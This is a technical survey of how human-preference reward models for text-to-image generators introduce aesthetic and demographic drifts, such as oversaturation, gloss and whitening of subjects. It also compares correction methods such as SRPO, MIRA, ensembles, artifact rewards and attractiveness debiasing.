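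The generator's weights never change, so the researcher can follow a single picture from start to finish. But this also limits the final picture to those the generator could already produce.

Fine-tuning may not go much further in practice, even though it changes the generator's weights. In *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering*, Meral, Oktay and colleagues (2026) took six image generators that other teams had fine-tuned on rewards and tried to imitate each one with its original, frozen version. To do this, they added a set of numbers to the frozen model's internal activations, keeping the set the same for every prompt and starting noise. This recovered 90.0% to 96.3% of the gain in reward. Most of the gain from fine-tuning was therefore within the original generator's abilities, and the images from both methods depend on what the particular generator can do as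 well as on what the reward model scores highly.

### The drifts reported in 2025 and 2026

Most reports of drift are remarks in papers about training methods. *DanceGRPO* (Xue, Wu and colleagues, 2025) mentions that using HPSv2.1 alone makes pictures look "oily". *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) studies the problem directly, but it too relies on judging colour by eye. *AdaGRPO* (2026) presents glowing ornament as an improvement. *Learning Sampling Parameters for Diffusion Models* (2026) shows HPSv3 scoring a colour picture higher than the black-and-white one the prompt requested, and reports that training passes this behaviour on to the generator.

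In the table, "observed" means that the authors looked at samples or simply stated the drift.

| Reward model | Reported drift | Generator or use | Reported by | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv2 | reddish tones | – | *Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference* | observed |
| HPSv2 | needless accessories, spots of light | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | *HPSv3* | observed |
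| HPSv2 | vivid, over-saturated colour | Janus-Pro-1B | Hong and colleagues | observed |
| HPSv2.1 | "oily" pictures | – | Xue and colleagues | observed |
| HPSv2.1 | gloss, bright edges | FLUX.1-dev | *Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference* | observed |
| HPSv3 | ornate detail, glowing elements | – | *AdaGRPO* | observed |
| HPSv3 | colour where the prompt asked for black and white | – | *Learning Sampling Parameters for Diffusion Models* | observed |
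| PickScore | purple images | – | *Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference* | observed |
| PickScore | colour energy 0.55 times the original generator's | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | Meral and colleagues | measured |
| PickScore | over-saturated colour | repeated selection among four generators' pictures | *HPSv3* | observed |
| ImageReward | overexposed areas | – | *Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference* | observed |
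| CLIP similarity | underexposure | – | *Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference* | observed |
| LAION predictor | a look of oil painting | scoring pictures from the web | *HPSv3* | observed |

The reports on HPSv2 and HPSv2.1 are the most consistent, since several teams using different generators describe shiny or strongly coloured pictures. In *Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference*, human raters judged realism excellent in 8.2% of FLUX.1-dev's pictures before the model was trained on HPSv2.1 with the method of Xue and colleagues, and in only 5.3% afterwards.

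The claims about a single tint or exposure are much weaker. The claims that HPSv2 favours red, PickScore favours purple and ImageReward favours overexposure all come from one sentence in that paper. It cites Xue and colleagues for the claim that CLIP favours underexposure, who say they added CLIP to the reward because it keeps pictures realistic.

### Do the generators explain the conflicts?

Some of these reports seem to contradict each other. *Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference* says that the usual reward models favour smooth images with little detail, while *HPSv3* shows that optimising for HPSv2 adds objects the prompt didn't ask for. Both could be right, because "detail" can mean fine texture or the number of things in the image. For example, a portrait can gain earrings and sparkles while its skin loses texture.

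The findings on PickScore's colours are harder to reconcile. The only measurement shows much weaker colour after training, which agrees with the muted look Shen and colleagues found with BrushNet. The over-saturated pictures in *HPSv3* came from a different procedure, in which a generator reworked the picture PickScore scored highest in a batch, and the cycle repeated. Faults introduced by the reworking could have built up over the cycles.

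Meral and colleagues also found that a global colour change recovers only 8% of PickScore's reward gain. Most of the gain must come from something else, so the faded colour may be largely a side effect, like the lost detail in the example above.

The generator clearly matters. Xue and colleagues trained two generators on HPSv2.1 with the same algorithm and scored the results in other ways. (GenEval tests whether a picture contains the right objects in the right number, colour and position.)

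| Generator | CLIP score before | CLIP score after | GenEval before | GenEval after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 0.363 | 0.380 | 0.421 | 0.521 |
| FLUX | 0.405 | 0.376 | 0.659 | 0.561 |

Optimising for HPSv2.1 made the older generator, Stable Diffusion 1.4, better at following prompts and the newer one, FLUX, worse. Stable Diffusion may have made so many mistakes that fixing them was an easy way to raise the reward, whereas FLUX had more to gain from changing its style. Whether HPSv2.1 appears to sacrifice the prompt for looks therefore depends on which generator is tested.

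### One generator, several rewards

Comparing rewards is fairer when the generator is the same. *Drifting Preference Optimization for One-Step Generative Models* (2026) trained SD-Turbo, a fast version of Stable Diffusion, on one reward at a time and then scored the resulting images with the other rewards. The table shows the change in each score from the untrained generator, with all scores except LAION's multiplied by 100.

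| Trained on | PickScore | CLIP | LAION predictor | HPSv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PickScore | +1.52 | −0.19 | +0.34 | −0.56 |
| CLIP | −0.84 | +2.15 | −0.56 | +1.02 |
| HPS | −0.75 | +1.35 | −0.66 | +3.62 |
| ImageReward | −0.34 | −2.49 | +0.26 | −3.24 |

Training on HPS moved all four scores in the same direction as training on CLIP. Training on PickScore moved all four the other way, although PickScore and HPSv2 began as the same encoder. We would expect this pattern if HPSv2 had kept more of CLIP's original scoring rule than PickScore did.

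That would be evidence of inheritance, but it comes from only one generator. Training FLUX.1-dev with HPSv2.1 as the reward raised its images' score on a newer aesthetic predictor from 5.87 to 6.02. The demographic comparison by Cai and colleagues also suggested against inheritance, since HPSv2.0 had moved further from CLIP than PickScore had. HPSv2 may have kept CLIP's way of matching images to prompts while learning new preferences about people.

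Optimisation also reveals faults that a reward model fails to penalise. Hong and colleagues found bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and merged bodies under every reward they tried. They then tested the scorers on 202 pairs of pictures, in which one picture had such a fault and the other didn't. HPS gave the picture without the fault the higher score in 108 pairs, ImageReward in 133 and the LAION predictor in only 84. A generator can therefore raise its HPS score while the anatomy in its pictures gets worse. The test doesn't show whether the encoder discards information about these faults or the preference labels didn't train the model to penalise them.

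### Skin exposure after optimisation

The audit by Abdel Magid and colleagues is the most thorough use of noise optimisation as a probe. They optimised images from three one-step generators (SDXL-Turbo, SD-Turbo and a version of PixArt-α) for PickScore, ImageReward, HPS, CLIP and the LAION predictor.

They added an untrained baseline reward. It divides a picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, breaks each block into wave patterns, and estimates how many of the fine, high-frequency patterns are strong enough to matter. This reward encodes no preferences about people, so any change in the people depicted must come from the generator or the optimisation. However, the paper's main text describes the baseline as maximising high frequencies, while the formula in the supplement penalises them. Maximising them would add fine texture, whereas penalising them would smooth it away, and smoothing could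 itself change how much skin a picture appears to show.

For the first experiment, the prompts named a gender and often an ethnicity and an activity, as in a full-body photo of a Black man riding a bike. A classifier flagged sexual content before and after optimisation. A second program measured skin exposure as

body skin / (body skin + face + clothes + hair)

with each term counted in pixels.

PickScore raised both measures more than any other scorer. It increased the share of flagged pictures by 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men, and its increase in skin exposure was 2.3 times as large for women. The classifier might flag women too readily, but that can't explain the gap in skin exposure, which was measured by counting pixels. ImageReward and the LAION predictor showed similar gender gaps in flagged pictures with SD-Turbo.

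HPS started from the same kind of encoder as PickScore and had a smaller effect, so CLIP alone can't account for PickScore's result. The labels are a plausible source. Pick-a-Pic's users wrote their own prompts, and Abdel Magid and colleagues cite earlier research that found child sexual abuse material in the dataset. Users evidently generated some sexual pictures, but nobody has checked whether they chose the picture with more exposed skin when the prompt didn't call for it.

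### From non-White to White

The second experiment tested whether optimisation changes the demographics of the people pictured. The prompts named an occupation but no gender or ethnicity. Generators rarely produce a varied set of people from such prompts, so Abdel Magid and colleagues first had to find starting noise that did.

They used FLUX.1-dev to generate three reference pictures for each of 120 combinations of ethnicity, gender and occupation. For each combination, they then adjusted random noise over 400 steps so that a neutral prompt such as "photo of a doctor" would produce a person resembling the references. They measured the resemblance with CLIP. They then ran the usual 100 optimisation steps on each reward, starting from that noise.

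To classify the generated pictures, they took real portraits of people who had stated their own race and gender, and averaged the portraits' CLIP features within each of eight groups. They then assigned each generated picture to the group whose average it most resembled.

| Reward | Non-White subjects classified as White afterwards |
|---|---|
| CLIP | 36.2% |
| ImageReward | 76.1% |
| HPS | 89.2% |

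Subjects who started as White nearly always stayed White. More than 39% of women were reclassified as men under ImageReward, and more than 26% under CLIP.

These figures may partly reflect the generator's tendencies. The starting noise came from a long search for a person the generator rarely produces, so almost any further change might bring back its usual White doctor. This is unlikely to be the full explanation, because the result depended on whether the noise was changed to raise or lower the reward. In the runs that lowered it, non-White subjects mostly remained non-White, and under HPS and ImageReward more people became Black.

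### Scoring matched pictures

Abdel Magid and colleagues also scored existing pictures, which takes the generator's response to the reward out of the test. They used three collections of matched pictures that vary mainly in race and gender, and fitted

score = β₀ + β₁ race + β₂ gender + β₃ (race × gender)

for each reward model, collection and prompt. The matches are imperfect, as Abdel Magid and colleagues acknowledge, because earrings, facial hair or backgrounds sometimes change too.

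HPS and ImageReward ranked images of White people highest and images of Asian people lowest. This held even for prompts such as "a photo of a dishonest person", so the preference doesn't come from linking White people with praise. PickScore and CLIP showed the same pattern more weakly. VQAScore, which uses a vision-language model to check whether an image matches its text, ranked White people highest for flattering prompts but much lower for unflattering ones.

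On average, 27.4 of the 30 prompts with the widest gender gaps were about occupations. These gaps tended to follow US employment statistics, with men scoring higher for jobs that mostly men do and women for jobs that mostly women do. However, men also scored higher for a substantial number of jobs held mainly by women, while the reverse did not happen.

Contrastive pretraining could explain the match with employment without any preference labels. If most web pictures captioned "nurse" show women, a woman's face helps CLIP match the caption, so CLIP learns to use it. This fits the smaller gaps in a collection that showed uniforms and workplaces, where the face adds less information. Employment figures don't explain the tilt towards men, which could come from web pictures or annotators.

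### Did preference training enlarge a tendency in CLIP?

One simple explanation for the rise from 36.2% for CLIP to 89.2% for HPS is that the tendency comes from the encoder and preference training strengthens it. The matched pictures seem to support this, since the effect is weak in CLIP's and strong in HPS's. ImageReward's 76.1% isn't direct evidence here, because its encoder is BLIP rather than CLIP.

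The unequal weights on the scores are a reason to doubt this reading. Abdel Magid and colleagues gave CLIP's score a weight of 0.01 and PickScore's a weight of 0.05, so if both scores use the customary scaling, CLIP had a fifth of PickScore's influence. HPS had a weight of 5, but its scores are normally about a hundred times smaller, so its influence was probably close to PickScore's. The cap on gradients may have evened out these differences, but part of CLIP's lower figure could reflect weaker optimisation.

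CLIP also served as the classifier, and a CLIP network helped to find the starting noise. Optimising a reward built on CLIP can shift CLIP's features without altering the person much, and the classifier would count that as a change of race. Abdel Magid and colleagues rejected a skin-tone classifier because shading affected it too strongly, but CLIP's features also respond to brightness, so a reward that merely lightened every picture might appear to turn people White. Overlap with CLIP is less of a concern for ImageReward's high figure, but lightening could still affect it if ImageReward does favour overexposure. Human judgments of the before and after pictures would address both problems.

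The strongest evidence conflicting with the claim that preference training enlarges CLIP's tendency is the comparison by Cai and colleagues, in which HPSv2.0 reversed CLIP's preference for White people. This doesn't refute the claim, because the two studies used different pictures and prompts, but for now the claim is only a reasonable hypothesis.

### Rewards built on an encoder without preference labels

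If preference labels were the only source of taste, a reward made without them should have none. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Image as Its Own Reward*, built such a reward on DINOv2, an encoder that learned from images without captions or labels. They froze the encoder and trained a small head *h* to tell reference pictures from the outputs of the generator they wanted to improve, Stable Diffusion 3. Its loss is

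max(0, 1 − *h*(reference)) + max(0, 1 + *h*(generated))

averaged over many pictures. The loss reaches zero when references score at least 1 and generated pictures at most −1. The head scores the picture as a whole and a random sample of small patches, and the generator trains to raise the combined score. Meanwhile the head keeps learning from the generator's newest pictures, so a trick that fools it soon stops working.

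People preferred the trained generator's pictures to the original's for aesthetics in 72.4% of comparisons. The reward favours a particular style, although Mao and colleagues describe DINO's guidance as unbiased. The references came from Qwen-Image, another generator, so the head learned whatever distinguishes Qwen-Image's pictures from those of Stable Diffusion 3. Mao and colleagues list richer colour saturation among the results. When they used anime pictures as references instead, the generator started drawing anime, and science-fiction references gave its pictures a science-fiction look. The encoder was the same each time, so the change in style came from the references.

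Human preferences may still influence the new reward through Qwen-Image's pictures, if its developers tuned it on people's choices. Mao and colleagues also replaced DINOv2 with SigLIP, an encoder trained on images and text, and saw similar improvements. They show only sample pictures, but measuring colour and brightness under both encoders, with the same references, would be a rare direct test of what the encoder contributes.

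Beltran-Velez and colleagues use real images as the references and work out what the encoder does in theory. Their reward is

*r*(*x*) = log [ *D*(*x*) / (1 − *D*(*x*)) ]

where *D*(*x*) is the estimated probability that a picture is real, computed from a frozen encoder's features. In the ideal case, training on this reward makes the smallest change to the generator that gives its pictures the same distribution of features as the real ones. Variation that the encoder can't see stays as it was. If the encoder ignored brightness, a generator that made every scene too dark would go on doing so.

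In this kind of reward, the reference images determine which look is favoured, and the encoder determines which differences between images count. The method also raised scores from human-preference models that were not used in its training. Those models therefore partly reward realism, which a generator can learn from photographs without preference labels.

### Separating the reward from the generator and the optimiser

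The drift in optimised images depends on the reward model's preferences, how the generator's pictures vary, and how strongly the generator is optimised. The optimisation can change the result even when the other two stay fixed. *Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference* trained FLUX.1-dev on PickScore during different parts of the process that turns noise into a picture. Annotators then chose the worst of three versions, checking for pictures that were too saturated, too smooth or short of detail. Training only on the last quarter of the noise levels made these faults significantly more common. The final steps settle texture and colour, so training only on those steps can change little else.

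Too much optimisation can also make the images poor evidence about the reward model. *Value Gradient Guidance for Flow Matching Alignment* (2025) reports that two direct maximisation methods easily reach LAION scores near 9, a level that usually means the generator has completely lost what it learned before. Images from that stage show which extreme inputs the predictor scores highly, but may reveal little about how it scores ordinary photographs. Hong and colleagues show only the first 1,200 of about 3,000 training steps for HPS because the measurements began to collapse soon afterwards.

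A better design would use the shift formula in reverse. Researchers could measure how brightness, colour and detail vary together in a generator's ordinary pictures, optimise gently with a known λ, and solve for the weights that would produce the observed shifts. They could do this for PickScore, HPSv2 and the OpenCLIP checkpoint behind both, with the data-free baseline as a control. None of the studies in the table of drifts did this, so a picture could have turned purple because of PickScore, the generator or the number of optimisation steps.

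## Methods of correction and what they achieved

Developers can correct an aesthetic bias while training the reward model, after it produces a score, while optimising a generator, or by combining several scorers. Most published methods work the same way whether the bias came from the encoder or the labels, but they require someone to specify the bias, and a few also require a way to measure it. The origin matters mainly for collecting more labels and averaging several reward models.

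### New labels and wider data

Ba and colleagues blame contrastive pretraining for the penalty on detail, but their remedy is a new set of labels. They train on triplets of a rejected picture, a preferred picture and a richer Pick-High picture. Their ICT model (short for "image-contained-text") is a CLIP network trained to predict how fully a picture contains what the prompt describes. Its target scores are

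richer picture: 1
preferred picture: min(CLIP similarity / θ, 1)
rejected picture: min(CLIP similarity / θ, the preferred picture's target)

where θ is the similarity that counts as a full match. Suppose θ is 0.30 and CLIP gives the preferred picture 0.24 and the rejected one 0.27. The preferred picture's target is 0.8. The rejected picture would get 0.9, but the cap lowers it to 0.8, so the two tie.

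For ordinary pictures, ICT's training targets come from CLIP, and people's choices affect them only through the cap. The targets rank the preferred picture strictly higher in 62.8% of test pairs, and CLIP does so in 64.3%. The trained ICT model reached 64.7%, about the same as CLIP without preference training and below PickScore's 74.8%. ICT may keep whatever aesthetic biases CLIP has among ordinary pictures, because its targets contain them.

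A second model, HP (for "high preference"), doesn't use the prompt. It adds a small head to CLIP's image encoder and trains with a margin loss,

max(0, *m* − (*s*₂ − *s*₁)) + max(0, *m* − (*s*₃ − *s*₂))

where *s*₁, *s*₂ and *s*₃ are the scores of the rejected, preferred and richer pictures. The loss is zero once each picture beats the one below it by at least *m*. HP matched 65.0% of human choices, and multiplying its score by ICT's gave 66.4%.

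Ba and colleagues report that this combined score beats PickScore by nearly 10 percentage points on average across three comparisons. It beat PickScore by 24.6 and 13.1 points on the two comparisons involving the richer picture, which the paper's own rule ranks first, but trailed it by 8.4 points on the comparison that people had judged.

The human votes on generated pictures are better evidence for the method. Ba and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo on their scorers, and ten annotators compared the results for 300 prompts. The HP-trained generator won 70.9% of comparisons with the original generator and 61.7% with a PickScore-trained one. The ICT-trained generator beat the original in 56.2% of comparisons. A scorer that poorly predicts choices between older pictures can therefore still improve a modern generator, perhaps because Pick-a-Pic contains few pictures as good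 as the ones that generator makes.

HPSv3 takes the more standard approach of broadening the training data, adding real photographs and pictures from newer generators. The extra data made it more accurate, but it still scored conventional pictures above pictures with the requested flaws in most of the pairs that Guo and colleagues tested. It also isn't clearly better than HPSv2.1 on faces. Across pictures from five generators, Mannering and colleagues found an average correlation between estimated attractiveness and score of 0.24 for HPSv3 and 0.23 for HPSv2.1.

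More labels should gradually reduce an inherited bias, provided the pictures in each pair differ in the relevant property. If the bias came from the labels, more labels of the same kind will reinforce it. Annotators who choose the more attractive face in 100,000 pairs will probably do the same in a million. Mannering and colleagues suggest changing how people label, with different wording, time limits or a separate rating for each quality.

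Altering the pictures during training is cheaper than collecting new labels. Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, trained a preference model on about five million votes and randomly changed the pictures' brightness, contrast and saturation as they went. The vote stays the same while the brightness changes, so brightness becomes a worse guide to the vote. In a linear regression on brightness alone, random changes shrink its weight by the factor

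σ² / (σ² + τ²)

where σ² is the variance of the original brightness differences within pairs and τ² is the variance that the random changes add. If the two are equal, the weight halves. If the original pairs never differed in brightness, σ² is zero and the weight shrinks to zero, so this would also remove the kind of inherited bias that ordinary labels leave untouched. (The two pictures in a pair must get different random changes for this to work.) It would equally weaken a liking for brightness that people really have, and it does nothing about composition or faces.

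### Subtracting attractiveness from the score

A developer who can't retrain a reward model can still adjust its output. Mannering and colleagues want the score to depend on attractiveness only when the prompt asks for it. For prompts that don't, they replace the score *S* with

Ŝ = *S* + β₀*A* + β₁

where *A* is the face's estimated attractiveness. They choose β₀ and β₁ to minimise

‖*S* − Ŝ‖² + λ *I*(*A*; Ŝ)

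The first term keeps the new score close to the old one. The second is the mutual information between attractiveness and the new score, which is zero when knowing one reveals nothing about the other. λ is eight times the variance of *S*.

Each of five generators produced 10,000 pictures, of which 1,000 were used to fit the formula and the other 9,000 to test it. The table gives the correlation between attractiveness and score before and after the adjustment.

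| Scorer | FLUX.2 Klein | LongCat-Image | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Stable Diffusion 3.5 | Z-Image-Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PickScore | 0.19 → 0.03 | 0.24 → 0.03 | 0.13 → 0.04 | 0.23 → 0.08 | 0.25 → 0.11 |
| HPSv2.1 | 0.10 → −0.01 | 0.26 → 0.06 | 0.24 → 0.08 | 0.29 → 0.07 | 0.26 → 0.10 |
| HPSv3 | 0.09 → −0.01 | 0.25 → 0.11 | 0.35 → 0.09 | 0.33 → 0.09 | 0.17 → 0.04 |
| MPS | 0.07 → 0.00 | 0.21 → 0.07 | 0.17 → 0.07 | 0.17 → 0.02 | 0.31 → 0.00 |

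For HPSv3 on Stable Diffusion 3.5, the correlation falls from 0.33 to 0.09. The loss itself explains most of what remains. If attractiveness and score both follow bell curves, their mutual information is −½ ln(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation. Let *b* be how much the adjustment lowers the score, in standard deviations, for each standard deviation of attractiveness. Taking the squared term as an average over pictures and dividing by the variance of *S*, the loss is

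*b*² + 4 ln[ 1 + (0.33 − *b*)² / (1 − 0.33²) ]

This is smallest at a *b* of about 0.27, which leaves a correlation of about 0.06. A larger λ would remove more of the correlation and move the scores further from their original values.

The method can be used without knowing where the bias came from, but it requires a measure of attractiveness. Mannering and colleagues use their attractiveness estimator, and if its training labels favoured young women, the adjustment will lower the scores of young women in particular. Subtracting attractiveness can also hide part of a real fault, because a badly generated face is both less attractive and technically worse.

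Correcting a leaderboard would require fitting a single formula across all the generators. Mannering and colleagues instead fitted β₀ and β₁ separately for each generator. Adding a constant to every score doesn't change the mutual information, so the squared term alone determines β₁, at the value that keeps that generator's average score unchanged. A generator that draws everyone as a film star would therefore keep its lead in average score.

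### SRPO: the same score under two phrases

*Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference*, from September 2025, describes a correction applied while a generator is training. The method, SRPO (semantic relative preference optimisation), scores each picture twice with the same reward model, once with a wanted phrase, such as "Realistic photo", placed before the prompt, and once with an unwanted phrase, such as "CG Render", added to it. The reward is the difference between the two scores.

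In a CLIP-based reward model, the score is the product of an image vector *f*(*x*) and a text vector. If the two phrases give the text vectors *c*₁ and *c*₂, then

reward = *f*(*x*) · *c*₁ − *f*(*x*) · *c*₂ = *f*(*x*) · (*c*₁ − *c*₂)

Now split each text vector into a shared part *s* and a remainder, so that *c*₁ = *s* + *d*₁ and *c*₂ = *s* + *d*₂. The shared part drops out:

reward = *f*(*x*) · (*d*₁ − *d*₂)

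Any taste that affects both scores equally therefore has no effect on the reward.

Suppose the vectors have only two coordinates, gloss and realism. Let "Realistic photo" give the text vector (0.8, 0.6) and "CG Render" give (0.8, −0.6). Both reward gloss equally and differ only in realism.

| Picture | Gloss, realism | Score with "Realistic photo" | Score with "CG Render" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
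| Plain | 0.2, 0.6 | 0.52 | −0.20 | 0.72 |
| Glossier | 0.7, 0.6 | 0.92 | 0.20 | 0.72 |
| More realistic | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.64 | −0.32 | 0.96 |

With the wanted phrase alone, the glossier picture wins easily. After subtraction it ties with the plain one, and the more realistic picture wins.

The cancellation is exact only because both phrases gave gloss the same weight. If "CG Render" gave (0.6, −0.8) instead, the difference between the text vectors would be (0.2, 1.4). The glossier picture would then beat the plain one by 0.10, so the bias would shrink to a quarter of its size under the wanted phrase alone. If the unwanted phrase gave gloss more weight than the wanted one, the reward would penalise gloss, which would be a new bias.

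Subtraction can also remove too much. Both phrases come with the same prompt, so much of the credit for matching the prompt is in the shared part and cancels as well. SRPO's developers offer a variant that avoids this,

reward = *f*(*x*) · [ *k* *c*₁ + (1 − *k*) *c*₂ ]

The two weights add up to 1, which keeps the shared part at full strength while multiplying the difference by *k*. In the table's example with *k* = 5, the weight on gloss stays at 0.8 and the weight on realism rises from 0.6 to 5.4. The reward still favours gloss, but much less than it favours realism.

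CLIP also scales every image vector to length 1, which the example ignores, so adding gloss to a picture reduces the realism component of its vector. The difference would be 1.2 for a purely realistic picture, (0, 1), and 0.85 for a picture with equal parts gloss and realism, (0.71, 0.71). The subtraction would then penalise gloss indirectly, even though both phrases have the same gloss component.

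### What people thought of the results

The SRPO paper trained FLUX.1-dev with HPSv2.1 as the reward model. Ten trained annotators and three experts took part in the evaluation of 500 prompts, with five annotators per prompt. The third row below is for SRPO's optimiser with the ordinary HPSv2.1 score.

| Training of FLUX.1-dev | Average HPSv2.1 score | Rated "excellent" overall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.289 | 5.3% |
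| DanceGRPO, the method of Xue and colleagues | 0.297 | 3.7% |
| SRPO's optimiser, ordinary score | 0.294 | 3.9% |
| SRPO | 0.289 | 29.4% |

The share of pictures rated excellent rose more than fivefold, while the HPSv2.1 score didn't change. The two methods that raised the score both lowered the human rating. The third row is the important control, because it shows that the gain came from the pair of phrases and not from the optimiser alone.

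The choice of phrases probably explains part of the gain, because the annotators' criteria included realism and freedom from artifacts, and the training reward favoured "Realistic photo". But the aesthetic ratings rose about as much as the realism ratings, with 40.5% of pictures rated excellent, up from 9.8%.

SRPO can be used without knowing where a bias came from or how to measure it, but it needs a phrase that the reward model can interpret. Words that are common in HPSv2's training prompts, such as "painting", worked best. "Cyberpunk" is rarer there, and training towards it left grid-like artifacts in the pictures. A bias without a common name would be hard to subtract this way. Scorers that don't use a prompt, such as aesthetics predictors, have no phrase to change, so the developers add a little noise to the picture and subtract the noisy picture's score from the clean one's.

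### Is the bias in the image branch?

The SRPO paper argues that reward bias originates mainly in the image branch, the part of the model that processes the picture, because no gradient flows back through the text branch during training. If this is right, it might suggest that the bias is inherited, since the image branch is the pretrained vision encoder.

The image branch of HPSv2.1 is no longer the encoder that pretraining produced. Preference training changed most of HPSv2's image layers and all of PickScore's, so a bias in either image branch could have come from web captions or from annotators.

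The reason given for the claim is also weaker than it sounds. The gradient that changes the picture is

∇ₓ *r* = *J*(*x*)ᵀ *c*

where *J*(*x*) describes how the image features respond to each pixel and *c* is the text vector. The text vector stays fixed, but it still decides which features the generator should increase. SRPO itself works by changing only *c*. In the version of HPSv2 where only text layers could learn, any taste from the labels must be in the text branch, and that version predicted human choices nearly as well as the full model.

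A better test would measure how much PickScore, HPSv2.1 and the OpenCLIP checkpoint they are both built on reward gloss under both phrases, before any subtraction. The SRPO experiments trained generators with all three models but compared the pictures after correction, when much of any shared bias should already have cancelled.

### Staying close to the original generator

*MIRA* takes a more general approach that doesn't require anyone to name the bias. It adjusts a generator's starting noise to raise a reward, as ReNO does, and adds a penalty when the pictures drift from what the generator would have made anyway. Its loss is

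−*r*(*x*) + β · KL(pictures from the new noise ‖ pictures from the original noise)

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two distributions are. Computing it exactly isn't feasible for images, so the method uses an approximation based on the generator's own denoising steps.

MIRA's developers tested its penalty with a reward for darkness. An earlier method, DNO, limited only how far the noise could move, and it produced almost black pictures that left out the white cat in the prompt. With MIRA's penalty, the picture got darker but still showed the cat. In a human study, people preferred MIRA's pictures to DNO's in 80.3% of comparisons.

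A penalty like this limits the damage a bias can do but does not change how the reward model scores images. In the earlier worked example, optimisation raised match to the prompt by 0.18 units and brightness by 1 unit. Halving the strength of the optimisation would reduce these increases to 0.09 and 0.5. A stronger penalty therefore reduces the improvement in prompt match and the unwanted brightness in the same proportion. It also helps preserve any biases the generator already had.

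### Averaging reward models

Shen and colleagues hoped that the biases of different reward models would cancel out. In their inpainting experiments, they ranked each prompt's 16 pictures under all nine reward models and trained on the two with the best and worst average ranks. Averaging ranks instead of scores keeps a model with large scores from dominating the result.

The table gives GPT-4's ratings of the trained generators, out of 100.

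| Reward used for training | BrushNet, BrushBench | BrushNet, EditBench | FLUX.1 Fill, BrushBench | FLUX.1 Fill, EditBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.4 | 57.0 | 83.9 | 67.0 |
| PickScore | 82.7 | 59.6 | 84.2 | 67.1 |
| HPSv2 | 79.9 | 57.7 | 84.7 | 68.2 |
| Ensemble of nine | 82.2 | 59.0 | 84.6 | 67.5 |

The ensemble never comes first. PickScore beats it on BrushNet, and HPSv2 beats it on FLUX.1 Fill. Its advantage is that it does fairly well with both generators, so a developer doesn't have to find out in advance which scorer suits which one. (GPT-4's preferences matched those of human raters in 86% of cases, which is good but leaves room for a difference of half a point to mean nothing.)

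Averaging several scorers removes only the part of a bias on which they differ. An equal average of their scores gives brightness the mean of their individual weights, so weights of +0.5 and −0.5 cancel, but +0.5 and +0.3 leave +0.4. Averaging ranks works slightly differently but has the same limitation.

The origin of a bias matters here because a bias that all nine scorers inherited would survive the averaging, whereas biases learned from different sets of labels would be more likely to cancel out. At least four of the nine are built on CLIP. The ensemble's taste is much closer to HPSv2's than to PickScore's, although Shen and colleagues place it squarely between the two. According to GPT-4's ratings of BrushNet's pictures, the ensemble lies 82% of the way from PickScore to HPSv2 in brightness and 74% of the way in both composition and colour. Most of the nine scorers apparently shift the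 average towards HPSv2's taste, but we can't tell from these figures whether they learned to do so from captions or from annotators.

In their 2026 extension, Shen and colleagues found that the simple ensemble was still open to reward hacking. Their new version scores each picture by the share of rival pictures it beats, averaged over the scorers. It then trains the generator to match the gap between those shares instead of widening the gap without limit. With tuned settings, GPT-4's ratings rose from 83.1 to 83.7 for BrushNet and from 87.6 to 88.5 for FLUX.1 Fill. But the new version also amplified the biases the reward models share, and Shen and colleagues had to give more weight to CLIP and another contrastive encoder to offset them. Dropping the weakest scorer from the original ensemble gave FLUX.1 Fill a slightly higher rating, 89.0.

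Mixing reward models can change the direction in which the rewards push, although the SRPO paper objects that it changes only their size. Adding two scores with different weights on brightness and realism changes the direction, and SRPO's own reward is a weighted sum of two scores. SRPO's advantage is that both its scores come from one network, so their shared biases are likely to match closely. With two separate networks, opposite biases cancel only if they happen to be the same size.

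### Adding checks for known faults

Another option is to keep the biased reward and add a second one for something it misses. Hong and colleagues built ArtifactReward to detect distorted objects and bodies. They prompt Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an existing vision-language model, with a yes-or-no question about whether a picture contains unrealistic artifacts. The reward is the probability of "no" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no".

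ArtifactReward was made by improving the question put to a model, without changing the model's weights. Starting from a one-line question, a program collected the pictures that the model misjudged, had a language model explain the errors and rewrite the question, and kept the versions that worked best. This took only about 200 labelled pictures. On the 202 test pairs where HPS did little better than chance, ArtifactReward picked the clean picture 80% of the time.

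They then trained the generator Janus-Pro-1B on HPS with and without the new reward. GPT-4o rated the results from 0 to 1.

| Training | Realism | Aesthetics | Consistency with the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.355 | 0.379 | 0.242 |
| HPS | 0.452 | 0.612 | 0.296 |
| HPS and ArtifactReward | 0.576 | 0.547 | 0.300 |

Realism rose, but the aesthetic rating fell. Hong and colleagues attributed the lower rating to less exaggerated colour. With the larger Janus-Pro-7B, training on HPS alone reduced realism from 0.547 to 0.475, and adding ArtifactReward raised it to 0.661. ArtifactReward doesn't measure saturation directly, so its useful effect on colour was accidental and might not occur with another generator.

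Ban and colleagues developed a more elaborate system that combines their preference model with checklists. A language model turns each training prompt into yes-or-no questions about what the picture should contain, and a vision-language model answers them. A second checklist covers things that should be absent, such as extra objects in a picture meant to be minimal. It applies only to prompts that another language model has classed as strict. A prompt for a country road in an Impressionist style allows a woman or some flowers, so the system doesn't penalise them.

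After training FLUX.2-dev on these rewards, Ban and colleagues examined 205 failures and found two recurring problems. The generator added garbled text, and it drifted towards photorealism even when prompted for an illustration. They wrote a detector for each problem. The photorealism detector compares the new picture with one from the original generator, because the drift is hard to detect from a single picture.

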